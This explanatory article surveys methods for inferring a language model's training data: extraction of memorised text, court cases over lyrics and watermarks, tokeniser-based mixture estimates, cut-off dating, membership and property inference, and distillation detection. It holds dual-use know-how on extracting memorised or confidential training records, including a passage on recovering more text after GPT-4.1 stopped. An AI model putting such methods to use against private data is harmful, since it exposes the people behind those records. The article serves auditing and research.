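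GPT-4.1 also continued *A Game of Thrones* at length, with the right characters and roughly the right events, but scored zero. Like the novel, its version has a pale shape slipping between the trees and a shadow emerging from them, but it describes them in different words. Reproducing the plot doesn't show that the model trained on the novel itself.

To check for false positives, the researchers tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of them could continue its opening. But one book is a small control group, and all four models also failed to continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012. The best reason to trust the positive results is the length of the matches.

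### Passages that are almost right

Researchers usually measure extraction more strictly. They give a model 50 tokens from its training data, let it pick the most probable token at each step, and count a success only if the next 50 tokens match exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, show how much memorized text this test can miss. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model produces the exact continuation about one time in seven. The passage still fails the standard test, because picking the most probable token at each step leads to a slightly different version. The exact text and two close variants have a combined probability of 36%.

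Their method searches for the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those that differ from the original by only a few tokens. The total is a lower bound on the true probability because the search doesn't find every variant. On Wikipedia passages, they counted a text as extractable if a model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it. For Olmo 2 32B, 1.42% of the passages met this standard with exact matching and 2.57% with near matching. Some passages had no chance of an exact match but more than an 85% chance of a near match.

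Accepting near matches weakens the evidence only slightly if the passage is long. In the earlier example, if any two of the 50 words can be wrong, and a wrong word doesn't affect the model's chances with the rest, the probability of success by luck rises from one in 10³⁰ to about one in 10²⁶.

In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) count how many tokens of a continuation are not the model's first choice. They report that about 90% of training sequences are only partly memorised, so exact matching misses them. By comparing the model's probabilities with those of a second model, they recovered some continuations that would otherwise have had one or two wrong tokens.

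The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because the continuations are only ten tokens long, and a model will get several of ten tokens right in a text it has never seen. If it has a 0.25 chance of guessing each token, it will match all ten about once in a million passages, so a tester who tries a million passages should expect about one perfect match by chance. The method is better suited to its intended problem, in which an attacker already has part of a private record and wants the rest.

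Both methods need token probabilities, so they are of little use with most commercial chatbots.

### What if the model doesn't repeat the text?

Failure to extract a text is weak evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of Harry Potter and refused to continue. More intensive runs recovered additional text from the books, so the model had memorised more than the first result showed.

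A tester may also give up too soon. If a model produces a passage one time in 100, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Filters can also hide the passage, because a company can block it from reaching the user without removing it from the model.

Some texts leave no recoverable copy in a model. Ahmed and colleagues took *The Duchess War* from Books3, a collection of books that has circulated online since 2020 and is a common source of training data. Perhaps none of the four companies trained on the novel, but it is at least as likely that some did and their models never memorised its opening.

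### Which copy did the model learn from?

Repetition shows that the model learned from the text, but it usually doesn't show where the developer got it. A long passage from Harry Potter could come from Books3, another pirate library, a copy that the company bought, or web pages that quote the book. Whisper's subtitle credits and the phrases from Chinese state media are also hard to trace to one source, because they appear in many places. A canary or a misprint found in only one edition would narrow the possibilities.

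A repeated passage also does not prove that the developer had the rest of the book. Publishers often put a first chapter online as a sample, and all the Harry Potter text that GPT-4.1 produced in the main experiment came from the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the words that the models repeated, except for the four books that Claude repeated almost in full.

### Why famous books are easier to detect

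Models memorise famous works far more than obscure ones, probably because the training data contains so many copies and quotations of the famous ones. In an early demonstration, Chang and colleagues' *Speak, Memory* (2023) gave OpenAI's models short passages from novels with a character's name removed and asked them to fill it in. The passages contained no other names, so a reader who didn't know the book would have had few clues. The models did best on books whose passages appeared most often on the web.

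One correct name proves very little, and someone who had only seen the film might recognise a scene, so the exercise is closer to a membership score than to extraction. It was still a useful warning that a test can work well on bestsellers and fail on most other books.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose a sample with the same slant, made up mostly of books that earlier work had found to be highly memorised by Llama 3.1 70B. Even so, they usually recovered no more than a tenth of a book. A novelist whose book is little known should expect to recover none of it, even if a company trained a model on it.

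### Song lyrics in a Munich court

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, has had the most success with this kind of evidence. It sued OpenAI over nine songs, and in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in its favour. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words or the chorus of a song were. The answers contained the lyrics, with some changes.

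According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the lawyers had also turned off online search in the custom chatbots they used to prevent retrieval, and ChatGPT did not search the web for any of the answers. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court ruled out chance because of the lyrics' length and complexity.

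In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court's judgment records as a fact that the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data, so the outputs had to prove only that the model still contained them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, writes that comparing the outputs with the originals was enough to convince the court that the model had memorised the songs, even without knowledge of the specific training data. This description makes the case sound like a pure inference from behaviour, because it omits that the court already took the lyrics' presence in the training data as a fact.

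The court ruled that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are a copy under German law, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs because the questions were too simple to have provoked them. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

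In July 2026 GEMA won a second case in the same court, against Suno, a company whose software generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail of the original but is still a copy.

### Getty's watermarks

The photo agency Getty Images had a different sort of evidence against Stability AI. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, Stability's image generator, sometimes added a distorted Getty watermark to new pictures. Like the ZDF subtitle credit, the watermark is strong evidence that the model was trained on material from that source, but not that it was trained on any particular item, because Getty puts the same mark on millions of pictures.

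The watermarks helped Getty with its trade mark claims. In November 2025 the High Court in London gave it what CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls a narrow success, limited to old versions of the model. But the watermarks couldn't show where the model was trained. Getty withdrew a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette. It also dropped its copyright claims about the outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

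The judge rejected the remaining argument, that the model was itself an illegal copy. IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, quotes her as writing that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works". Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

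The London and Munich rulings may conflict on the law, and The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between them, but their technical findings concern different works and different evidence. A model can contain nearly all of one book and no recoverable trace of another, so whether it stores its training data has to be tested for each work.

### The American rulings

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on authors' claims against Anthropic and Meta. Both found that training a language model on copyrighted books can, with limits, be fair use, an exception to copyright in American law. Both judges also noted, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, that the authors had not presented convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books.

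This lack of evidence about outputs doesn't show that the models had memorised nothing. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the whole of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Their results for Claude came out after the ruling on Anthropic. Neither finding would necessarily have helped the authors who sued, because a model's ability to recite Harry Potter is weak evidence that it can recite their books.

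The companies' own records showed which collections they had downloaded, so the authors didn't need outputs to establish that the companies had used their work. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about books it had taken from pirate libraries.

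## Can the make-up of the training data be estimated?

A model that recites *1984* must have learned from the novel's text, but the recitation doesn't indicate how much of the training data was fiction, or English, or less than a year old. Outsiders can estimate some of these proportions, most precisely from the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into the tokens a model reads. Many companies publish their tokenisers.

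### How a tokeniser records its data

A tokeniser has a fixed list of pieces, such as "the" or "ing". Most developers create the list with a procedure called byte-pair encoding, which they run on a large sample of text before they train the model:

1. Split the text into words, and the words into single characters (strictly, bytes).
2. Count every pair of neighbouring pieces, and merge the most frequent pair into a new piece wherever it occurs.
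3. Record the merge, count again and repeat until the list is long enough. GPT-4o's has about 200,000 pieces.

The order of the merges therefore depends on which pairs were most common in the sample. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed how to get proportions from this order. Suppose a tokeniser's sample contained only English and the programming language Python, and that typical texts contain these pairs (the numbers are invented):

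| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of Python |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 25 | 5 |
| s + e | 8 | 20 |
| i + n | 18 | 8 |

If a is the share of English, 1,000 characters of the mixture contain "th" 5 + 20a times, "se" 20 − 12a times and "in" 8 + 10a times. The first merge was "th", so it must have been at least as common as "se":

5 + 20a ≥ 20 − 12a, so a ≥ 0.47

The second was "se", so it must have been at least as common as "in":

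20 − 12a ≥ 8 + 10a, so a ≤ 0.55

Two merges are enough to narrow the share of English to between 47% and 55%, and a real tokeniser has tens of thousands. Because the tester's samples never match the developer's text exactly, some of the inequalities conflict, so the method finds the proportions that violate them least.

Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenisers they built from known mixtures. For mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 points for random guessing. For mixtures of five kinds of mostly English material, such as books, web pages and academic papers, the error was about 1.3 points, because these kinds of text share most of their vocabulary.

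In those tests, the counts came from the same collections as the text used to build the tokenisers, which an outsider can't arrange for a commercial tokeniser. When the researchers built tokenisers from web pages in ten languages but took their counts from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. Estimates with that error can still distinguish a mostly English sample from a multilingual one.

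An estimated 99% of the text used to train GPT-2's tokeniser was English, which fits OpenAI's description of an English-only collection. Code made up an estimated 63% of the text for GPT-3.5 and 58% for the first two versions of Claude. The estimated share of text in languages other than English rose from 3% for GPT-3.5 to 39% for GPT-4o. The finding that 68 languages each made up at least 0.1% of the text for GPT-4o is less secure, because the error could easily be larger than 0.1 percentage points.

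### The tokeniser's data may not be the model's data

This method needs the tokeniser, so a tester who can only chat with a model can't use it. Companies publish tokenisers so that customers can work out what a query will cost, but Anthropic did not publish the one for Claude 3. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokeniser can run without its list of merges, so a company could publish the pieces and keep the order of the merges secret. It would also have to renumber the pieces, because their numbers usually follow that order.

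A more basic limit is that the estimates describe the text used to train the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model and web crawls 82%. From the tokeniser, Hayase and colleagues estimated 23% books and 11% web pages. They suspect that Meta built the tokeniser from a separate sample with more books. However, *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama's pretraining data as the source of its tokeniser. If that is right, either Meta sampled the data in different proportions for the tokeniser or the estimate is badly wrong.

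Developers also reuse tokenisers. OpenAI used GPT-2's tokeniser for GPT-3, although the text used to train that tokeniser was only one part of GPT-3's training data. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list from GPT-3.5 and added 27,744. An auditor who analysed the whole list without noticing this would mostly measure OpenAI's data.

### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Individual tokens can also give clues about the training data. Soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, people noticed odd Chinese entries in its tokeniser. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes a journalist's report that more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese entries came from spam websites.

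Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had experts label every token of more than two Chinese characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Of about 1,660 such tokens, 459 related to online gambling and 219 to pornography. Including other categories, such as pirated games, the researchers classed 47% as polluted, compared with 1% for Alibaba's Qwen, 0.2% for DeepSeek and none for the older GPT-4.

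Spam could have been well under half of the Chinese text itself, because spammers repeat the same phrases word for word. Those phrases easily become single pieces, while ordinary writing is too varied for many long phrases to do so. On one Chinese news page in a public collection, a gambling phrase appeared 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom of the page.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated the amount of spam from the numbers of a tokeniser's pieces, because pieces with low numbers tend to be more common. They measured the relationship between number and frequency in public collections and applied it to the pieces in another tokeniser. On mC4, a public collection where they could check the answer, they estimated that 3.1% of the Chinese text was polluted, and the true figure was 2.1%.

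Researchers estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they added such pages to a public text collection at that rate and built a tokeniser from it, her name was token number 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary (185,946). But the public collection was mostly English, so this result fits a 0.5% share of all the training text better than a 0.5% share of the Chinese part, and only OpenAI could check either figure.

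These pieces also affect the model's behaviour. When asked to repeat a piece, GPT-4o succeeded with 96% of normal Chinese pieces but only 54% of polluted ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the spam was in the pretraining data but not in later training. Alternatively, OpenAI may have removed much of the spam after building the tokeniser, in which case the pieces would be evidence of text that the model hardly saw.

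Rare pieces can help to show whether a particular dataset was in the text used to train a tokeniser. Common strings become pieces with or without that dataset, but if a piece is a string that the dataset repeats constantly and that is rare elsewhere, the dataset may be why it became a piece. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) built a test on this idea that compares the tokeniser with 8 to 20 others trained on known datasets. They argue that the order of the merges, though useful for estimating proportions, adds almost nothing when testing for a single dataset.

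### When does a model's knowledge end?

Developers usually state a knowledge cut-off, the date at which the training data end. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured the date from behaviour instead. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured a model's average perplexity on each month's versions. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia. The method needs grey-box access.

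Three families of models trained on the Pile, a public collection, had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia pages from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Since RedPajama's data are public, Cheng and colleagues could find out why. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in the data were versions from before 2023. Most of them came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages whose new editions contain a lot of old material. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ by a few characters.

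A tester with black-box access can estimate a model's training cut-off by asking about dated events. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked each model 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the drop came in September 2023, although *gpt oss*, the document OpenAI published with the model, gives a cut-off of June 2024. Asking a model for its cut-off can't replace this test, because the model's answer can be wrong. gpt-oss-120b gave its cut-off as September 2021, and Grok 4 gave a date a year too early.

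Some models' scores dropped twice. Claude Sonnet 4's average score (out of 2) fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops may reflect separate stages of training. However, in the same results, the first drop for Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models came within a week of Claude's. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training at the same point, so probably the questions became harder or the web had less coverage of the news.

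The questions also have to be about facts that can't be worked out by reasoning. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop in performance after the cut-off when models answered mathematics and physics questions drawn from 26 months of material.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) use 200 multiple-choice questions for each month about Chinese and American markets and economic news. They look for the first month in which accuracy has fallen to a new, lower level. They repeat the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

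| Model | Stated cut-off | First month at the lower level | Middle 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

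GPT-5.6 Sol may know some facts from after its stated cut-off, but the range also includes March, when one would expect its accuracy to be low. The drop was much clearer in a separate test on company earnings, where Sol recalled 87% of the figures published before the drop began and 31% of those published after it ended. Claude Haiku 4.5 is harder to date because it knew so little of the material. Its accuracy was 37% for January 2025 and 27% for February, compared with 25% for guessing.

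Four older models, whose training data could not have included the answers, scored close to 25% on the questions, so the later questions are unlikely to have been harder to guess. The later facts could still have been more obscure.

Stated and measured cutoff dates differ partly because "cutoff" can be defined in different ways. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. The measured date matches the February date. A company that publishes only the end date of its training data could seem to be overstating its model's knowledge, even though that date is correct.

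### Who is in the data?

A hospital that trains a chatbot on its patients' records may want to keep some statistics confidential, for example the share of patients who are women or have a certain disease. Property inference means estimating such a share from the model. The simplest way is to have the model write many records and count how many describe a woman or someone with the disease. But if the model always picks the most probable word, every patient it invents could be a woman even if only 60% of the real patients are.

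Testers can correct for this with reference models:

1. Assemble sets of similar records in which the share of women is known, for example 30%, 50% and 70%.
2. Train a copy of the same base model on each set.
3. Collect many outputs from each copy and count words that are more common in women's records.
4. Count the same words in the target model's outputs, and see which share of women would produce that count.

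If the words appear in 2%, 4% and 6% of the three copies' outputs and in 5% of the target's, the estimate is 60%. Studies of speech recognisers inferred a shortage of Black speakers in the training data from error rates, without such reference models.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, adapted both approaches to language models. They report that the attacks succeeded on several base models, each given extra training on ChatDoctor, a specialised dataset of medical questions and answers. An outsider estimating the share of women in a chatbot's pretraining data could not build comparable reference models, and post-training may have changed how often the chatbot mentions women.

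### How much of a collection did the developer use?

A photo agency may want to know what share of its pictures a company used. Membership tests are usually too weak to settle the question for a single picture, but their scores for a whole collection can give an estimate of the share. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, propose a method for image generators that requires neither reference models nor pictures known to be outside the training data:

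1. Have a different type of image generator produce a variation on each picture in the collection. The variations are new, so the company can't have trained on them.
2. Pass the original pictures through the part of that generator that compresses and rebuilds images, so that both sets have the same technical flaws.
3. Run several membership tests on both sets.
4. Estimate how many of the original pictures have scores like those of the variations.

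Suppose 40% of the variations score below a certain point, but only 10% of the originals do. If unused pictures score like the variations, 40% of the unused originals should also score below that point. Unused pictures can then make up at most a quarter of the collection (0.10 / 0.40), so the company used at least three quarters of it.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 pictures at a time, with four ways of doing the last step. Using the best of these for each model, the average error was 6 to 11 percentage points on four models that generate an image piece by piece, and 22 points on a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. Always answering "half" would give an average error of about 25 points if the true shares were spread evenly. Without step 2, the best error on the diffusion model fell to 13 points.

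Łapacz and colleagues left out the case in which the company had used none of the pictures, because other methods address it. But an agency can't assume that its collection was used, and the version without step 2 tended to overestimate small shares. Before relying on an estimate of 10%, the agency would want to know how often the method gives that estimate when the true share is zero.

The method took about 43 minutes of computing time on one model, compared with more than 1,500 hours to train a single reference model. But the membership tests depend on how well the model predicts each picture, which commercial image generators don't normally show.

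### Feeding a model its own output

Better membership scores should make these estimates more accurate. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) get extra information about membership by feeding a model's output back to it several times. They found that a picture from the training data changes slowly, while one that wasn't in the data soon turns into something else.

In one experiment, researchers covered 60% of each of a set of pictures and had a diffusion model fill in the missing part repeatedly. They then checked whether the result looked more like the original than any of ten other pictures of the same kind of object. This was true for 31% of the pictures from the training data and 7% of the others, compared with 9% expected by chance.

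For a language model, the procedure starts with a passage of fixed length. The model adds a few tokens to the end, the same number are dropped from the beginning, and this repeats until none of the original text is left. On the open model Pythia-6.9B, the best existing membership test identified 18.4% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over seven kinds of text. Adding measurements from this procedure raised the figure to 24.3%. Using the same number of queries on slightly altered copies of the text lowered it to 10.2%, so the extra queries alone don't explain the gain.

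The results varied widely, from about 5% of posts on the technology forum Hacker News to about 75% of mathematics problems. The benchmark also exaggerates the difference between the two groups, because its makers kept only unseen texts that share little wording with the training data. To combine the measurements, the researchers also needed grey-box access and examples known to be in or out of the training data, and few outsiders have either for a commercial chatbot.

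### What developers disclose

Researchers can check an estimate properly only if the developer has published the data, as with the Pile and Olmo 3. More often, developers disclose only part of it. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, names the public Nvidia datasets that supplied about 70% of the tokens but doesn't fully list the rest. The mixture also changed throughout training, from 19 datasets at the start to 57, so even a correct overall percentage would not describe what the model was learning from at a given point.

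OpenAI describes gpt-oss's data as trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Almost any estimate of the proportions would fit this description.

Two laws now require developers to disclose more about their training data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, providers list the main public datasets and the largest web domains they collected from (in most cases the top 10% by amount of content), and they can give the total size as a broad range. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including their sources, the period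 of collection and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Developers can again give the size as a general range.

A dated summary could help check an estimated cut-off, and a list of domains could confirm that a source was used. Neither law requires the percentages needed to check whether, say, 39% of a model's text was in languages other than English.

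## Can behaviour show that a model was trained on another model's output?

Some chatbots identify themselves as a competitor's model. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has answered "hi" by saying it is Claude, and DeepSeek V3 has called itself ChatGPT. People often take this as a sign of distillation, because a model trained on Claude's answers might have learned to call itself Claude.

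Many models misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of 102 models with 32 prompts such as "What is your name?", in English and Chinese and without a system prompt. More than a third of the models claimed to be another model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5 did so 39% of the time. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. The 11 included models from the French company Mistral and from the Allen Institute for AI.

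### Why would a model give the wrong name?

A model that says it is ChatGPT may have been distilled from ChatGPT, but it may also have learned this answer from the web, which is full of chatbot conversations and articles about chatbots. A model trained to predict this text may learn that the usual answer to "who are you?" is "I'm ChatGPT", even if its developer never sent ChatGPT a question. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related mistake, in which a model directs users to another company's documentation, and attributes it to references to popular services in general training data.

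A missing system prompt can also lead a model to give the wrong name. A chatbot's system prompt usually includes the model's name, but a tester using an API may not supply a system prompt. The model can then fall back on a name it learned from distillation or from the web. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) gave the latest Claude and OpenAI models no system prompt and asked which model they were. They correctly identified their family, such as Claude, but not their size or version.

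A model that identifies itself as another company's model may sometimes be right. Świstak (2026), in *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, mentions reports that some Chinese providers secretly passed their users' requests to Anthropic's models.

A model could reply "I am Claude" in any of these cases, so the reply can't distinguish between them. Claude also misidentifies itself when asked in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in response to one prompt and DeepSeek in response to another, and according to *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, Opus 4.8 sometimes said it was Qwen. Anthropic had little to gain from training Claude on the answers of weaker models, and Chinese web pages that quote those models are a simpler explanation. If Claude can make this mistake without distillation, so can Kimi when it calls itself Claude.

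The name a model gives itself can depend heavily on the language of the question. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a model called hy3-preview gave its own name 98% of the time in Chinese and 1% of the time in French. Its developer probably used mostly Chinese examples to teach the model its name.

A model that always identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on a rival's output. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity in stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up when a model was evasive. Kimi K2.5 claimed a wrong identity in 61% of conversations, but the next version, K2.6, did so in 11%. Between two versions of Qwen, the rate fell from 74% to 14%. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly in their own identity. Such training would correct the name without removing anything else the models had learned from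 a rival.

### Can a model's style identify its teacher?

Style is harder to hide than a name. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how distinctive it is:

1. They sent the same prompts to five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) and collected 11,000 answers from each.
2. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per chatbot to predict which one had written each answer.
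3. They tested it on the remaining answers.

The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers themselves managed only 60% to 70% with two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*. The classifier also did well when Sun and colleagues altered the answers and trained it again on the altered text:

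| Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as bold text and lists | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's style. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

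Identifying a model's teacher from its style is much harder. The classifier has to choose one of the models it was trained to recognise, even if none of them wrote the text. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of its training, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. When they left out ChatGPT, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model that came out months after the version of ChatGPT they tested. ChatGPT can't have learned its style from Phi-4, so a resemblance doesn't show which model came first. Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from similar data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that independently trained models sometimes behave more alike than a model and its real descendant.

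A style classifier needs only black-box access, and its error rate is easy to measure when it is used to identify which of five known chatbots wrote a text. When it is used to judge whether a model was trained on Claude's output, its false positive rate is unknown. Measuring that rate would require comparable models known not to have been trained on Claude's output, and few recent models can be free of it because so much of it is on the web.

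### Does Kimi K3 write like Claude?

Current models can do this kind of classification without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The best three named the right company for about 98% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for at most 35% of the other texts. They attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude.

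These models may have learned from Claude, or the classifiers may have failed to recognise them and fallen back on a famous name. Desai and colleagues looked at the reasons the classifiers gave. For most open-weight models mistaken for Claude, the classifiers cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests that they were falling back on a famous name. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, they cited the same dry wit that they found in Claude's texts and found far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same change. This is good evidence that Kimi's writing has moved closer to Claude's, but weaker evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers itself, because text by Claude from other sources could have had the same effect.

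A model's style and the name it gives can also suggest different origins. Kimi K2.6 gave a wrong name much less often than K2.5, but Claude Fable 5.2, the best classifier, recognised fewer of K2.6's texts as Moonshot's (77%, down from 93%). In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, researchers trained student models on answers that one model wrote while imitating another. The students picked up the imitated style but tended to give the name of the model that had written the answers.

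### Comparing a suspect with models whose history is known

Style classifiers look for resemblance to a particular model. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, compare a suspect with two groups of models, one that has some property and one that doesn't:

1. Put a fixed set of questions to the suspect and to all the models in both groups.
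2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. For each pair of models, measure how far apart their answers to each question are, and combine the results into one distance.
4. Place the models on a map that preserves these distances as well as possible.
5. Train a classifier on the positions of the known models, and apply it to the suspect.

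If d₁ to dₘ are the distances between two models' answers to m questions, the combined distance is:

d = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₘ²) / m]

Helm and colleagues tried this on 100 versions of a small Qwen model, each with extra training on posts from Yahoo Answers. For half of them, that training included posts about politics. Five questions about politics separated the two groups well, while five on unrelated subjects did only slightly better than chance.

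A tester who doesn't know which questions are useful can compensate by asking more questions. If 80% of the possible questions are useless, five chosen at random will all be useless about a third of the time (0.8⁵), but 30 will all be useless only about once in 800 tries.

The method needs only black-box access to the suspect model, but it also needs the two groups of models. Testing for distillation from Claude, which Helm and colleagues did not try, would take dozens of models that had certainly learned from Claude and dozens that had not. A tester could make them from an open-weight model and measure the false positive rate on a few kept out of the classifier's training. That rate would apply to a commercial model only if that model resembled those in the groups.

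### Can the order of the training data prove descent?

A company might also take another developer's model, train it a little further and sell it as its own. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a test for this with a false positive rate that can be calculated exactly. It relies on the fact that models remember text from late in their training better than text from early on:

1. The original developer shuffles its training data, as most do anyway, and keeps a record of the order.
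2. It later draws a sample of passages and measures the probability that the suspect gives to each.
3. It adjusts for how predictable each passage is, using a model that has no connection with the original.
4. It checks whether the suspect favours the passages that came later in the original's training.

The order was random, so an unrelated model can favour the later passages only by luck. Canaries are reliable for the same reason.

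The effect is tiny. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models on their own training data, the correlation between a passage's position and its probability was usually between 0.001 and 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of 0.01 could easily arise by chance with 1,000 passages, but with 100,000 it would do so less than once in 1,000 tests. They also tested more than 40 models that others had made from the open Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, a result as strong as the one observed would occur by chance at most once in 100 million tests. They also found an apparent error in Pythia's documentation, which says that one model was trained on a version of the data without duplicates. That model's probabilities matched the order of the version with duplicates too closely to be explained by chance.

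The tester needs the original training data in the order it was used, and only the developer of a closed model has this. Access to the suspect model's token probabilities helps, but Kuditipudi and colleagues also got clear results by estimating them from the model's text replies.

A positive result shows that the suspect model depends in some way on the original's training run. All the descendants in these experiments started from the original's weights, so it is unknown whether the test would detect a model that only learned from the original's answers. Most accusations of distillation involve training on answers, because the weights of models such as Claude are secret.

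### Can a student reveal what its teacher was shown?

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. The teacher may also receive a correct answer that the student doesn't, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case.

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, found that the student can still reveal which records the teacher used. Their test works as follows:

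1. Train eight reference models in the same way as the suspect, but without the record in question.
2. Show the suspect the question and the correct answer from the record, and have it write eight answers.
3. For each token in these answers, compare the suspect's probability with the highest one that any of the reference models gives:

gap = log p(suspect) − highest log p(reference models)

4. Average the gaps over all the tokens, giving negative gaps only a small weight. A high average suggests that the record was used.

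The test had an average AUC of 0.875 across 15 models, compared with 0.614 for the best existing membership test for each model. The usual test, which measures the loss on the correct answer, performed close to chance in mathematics because the student had never learned to reproduce that answer.

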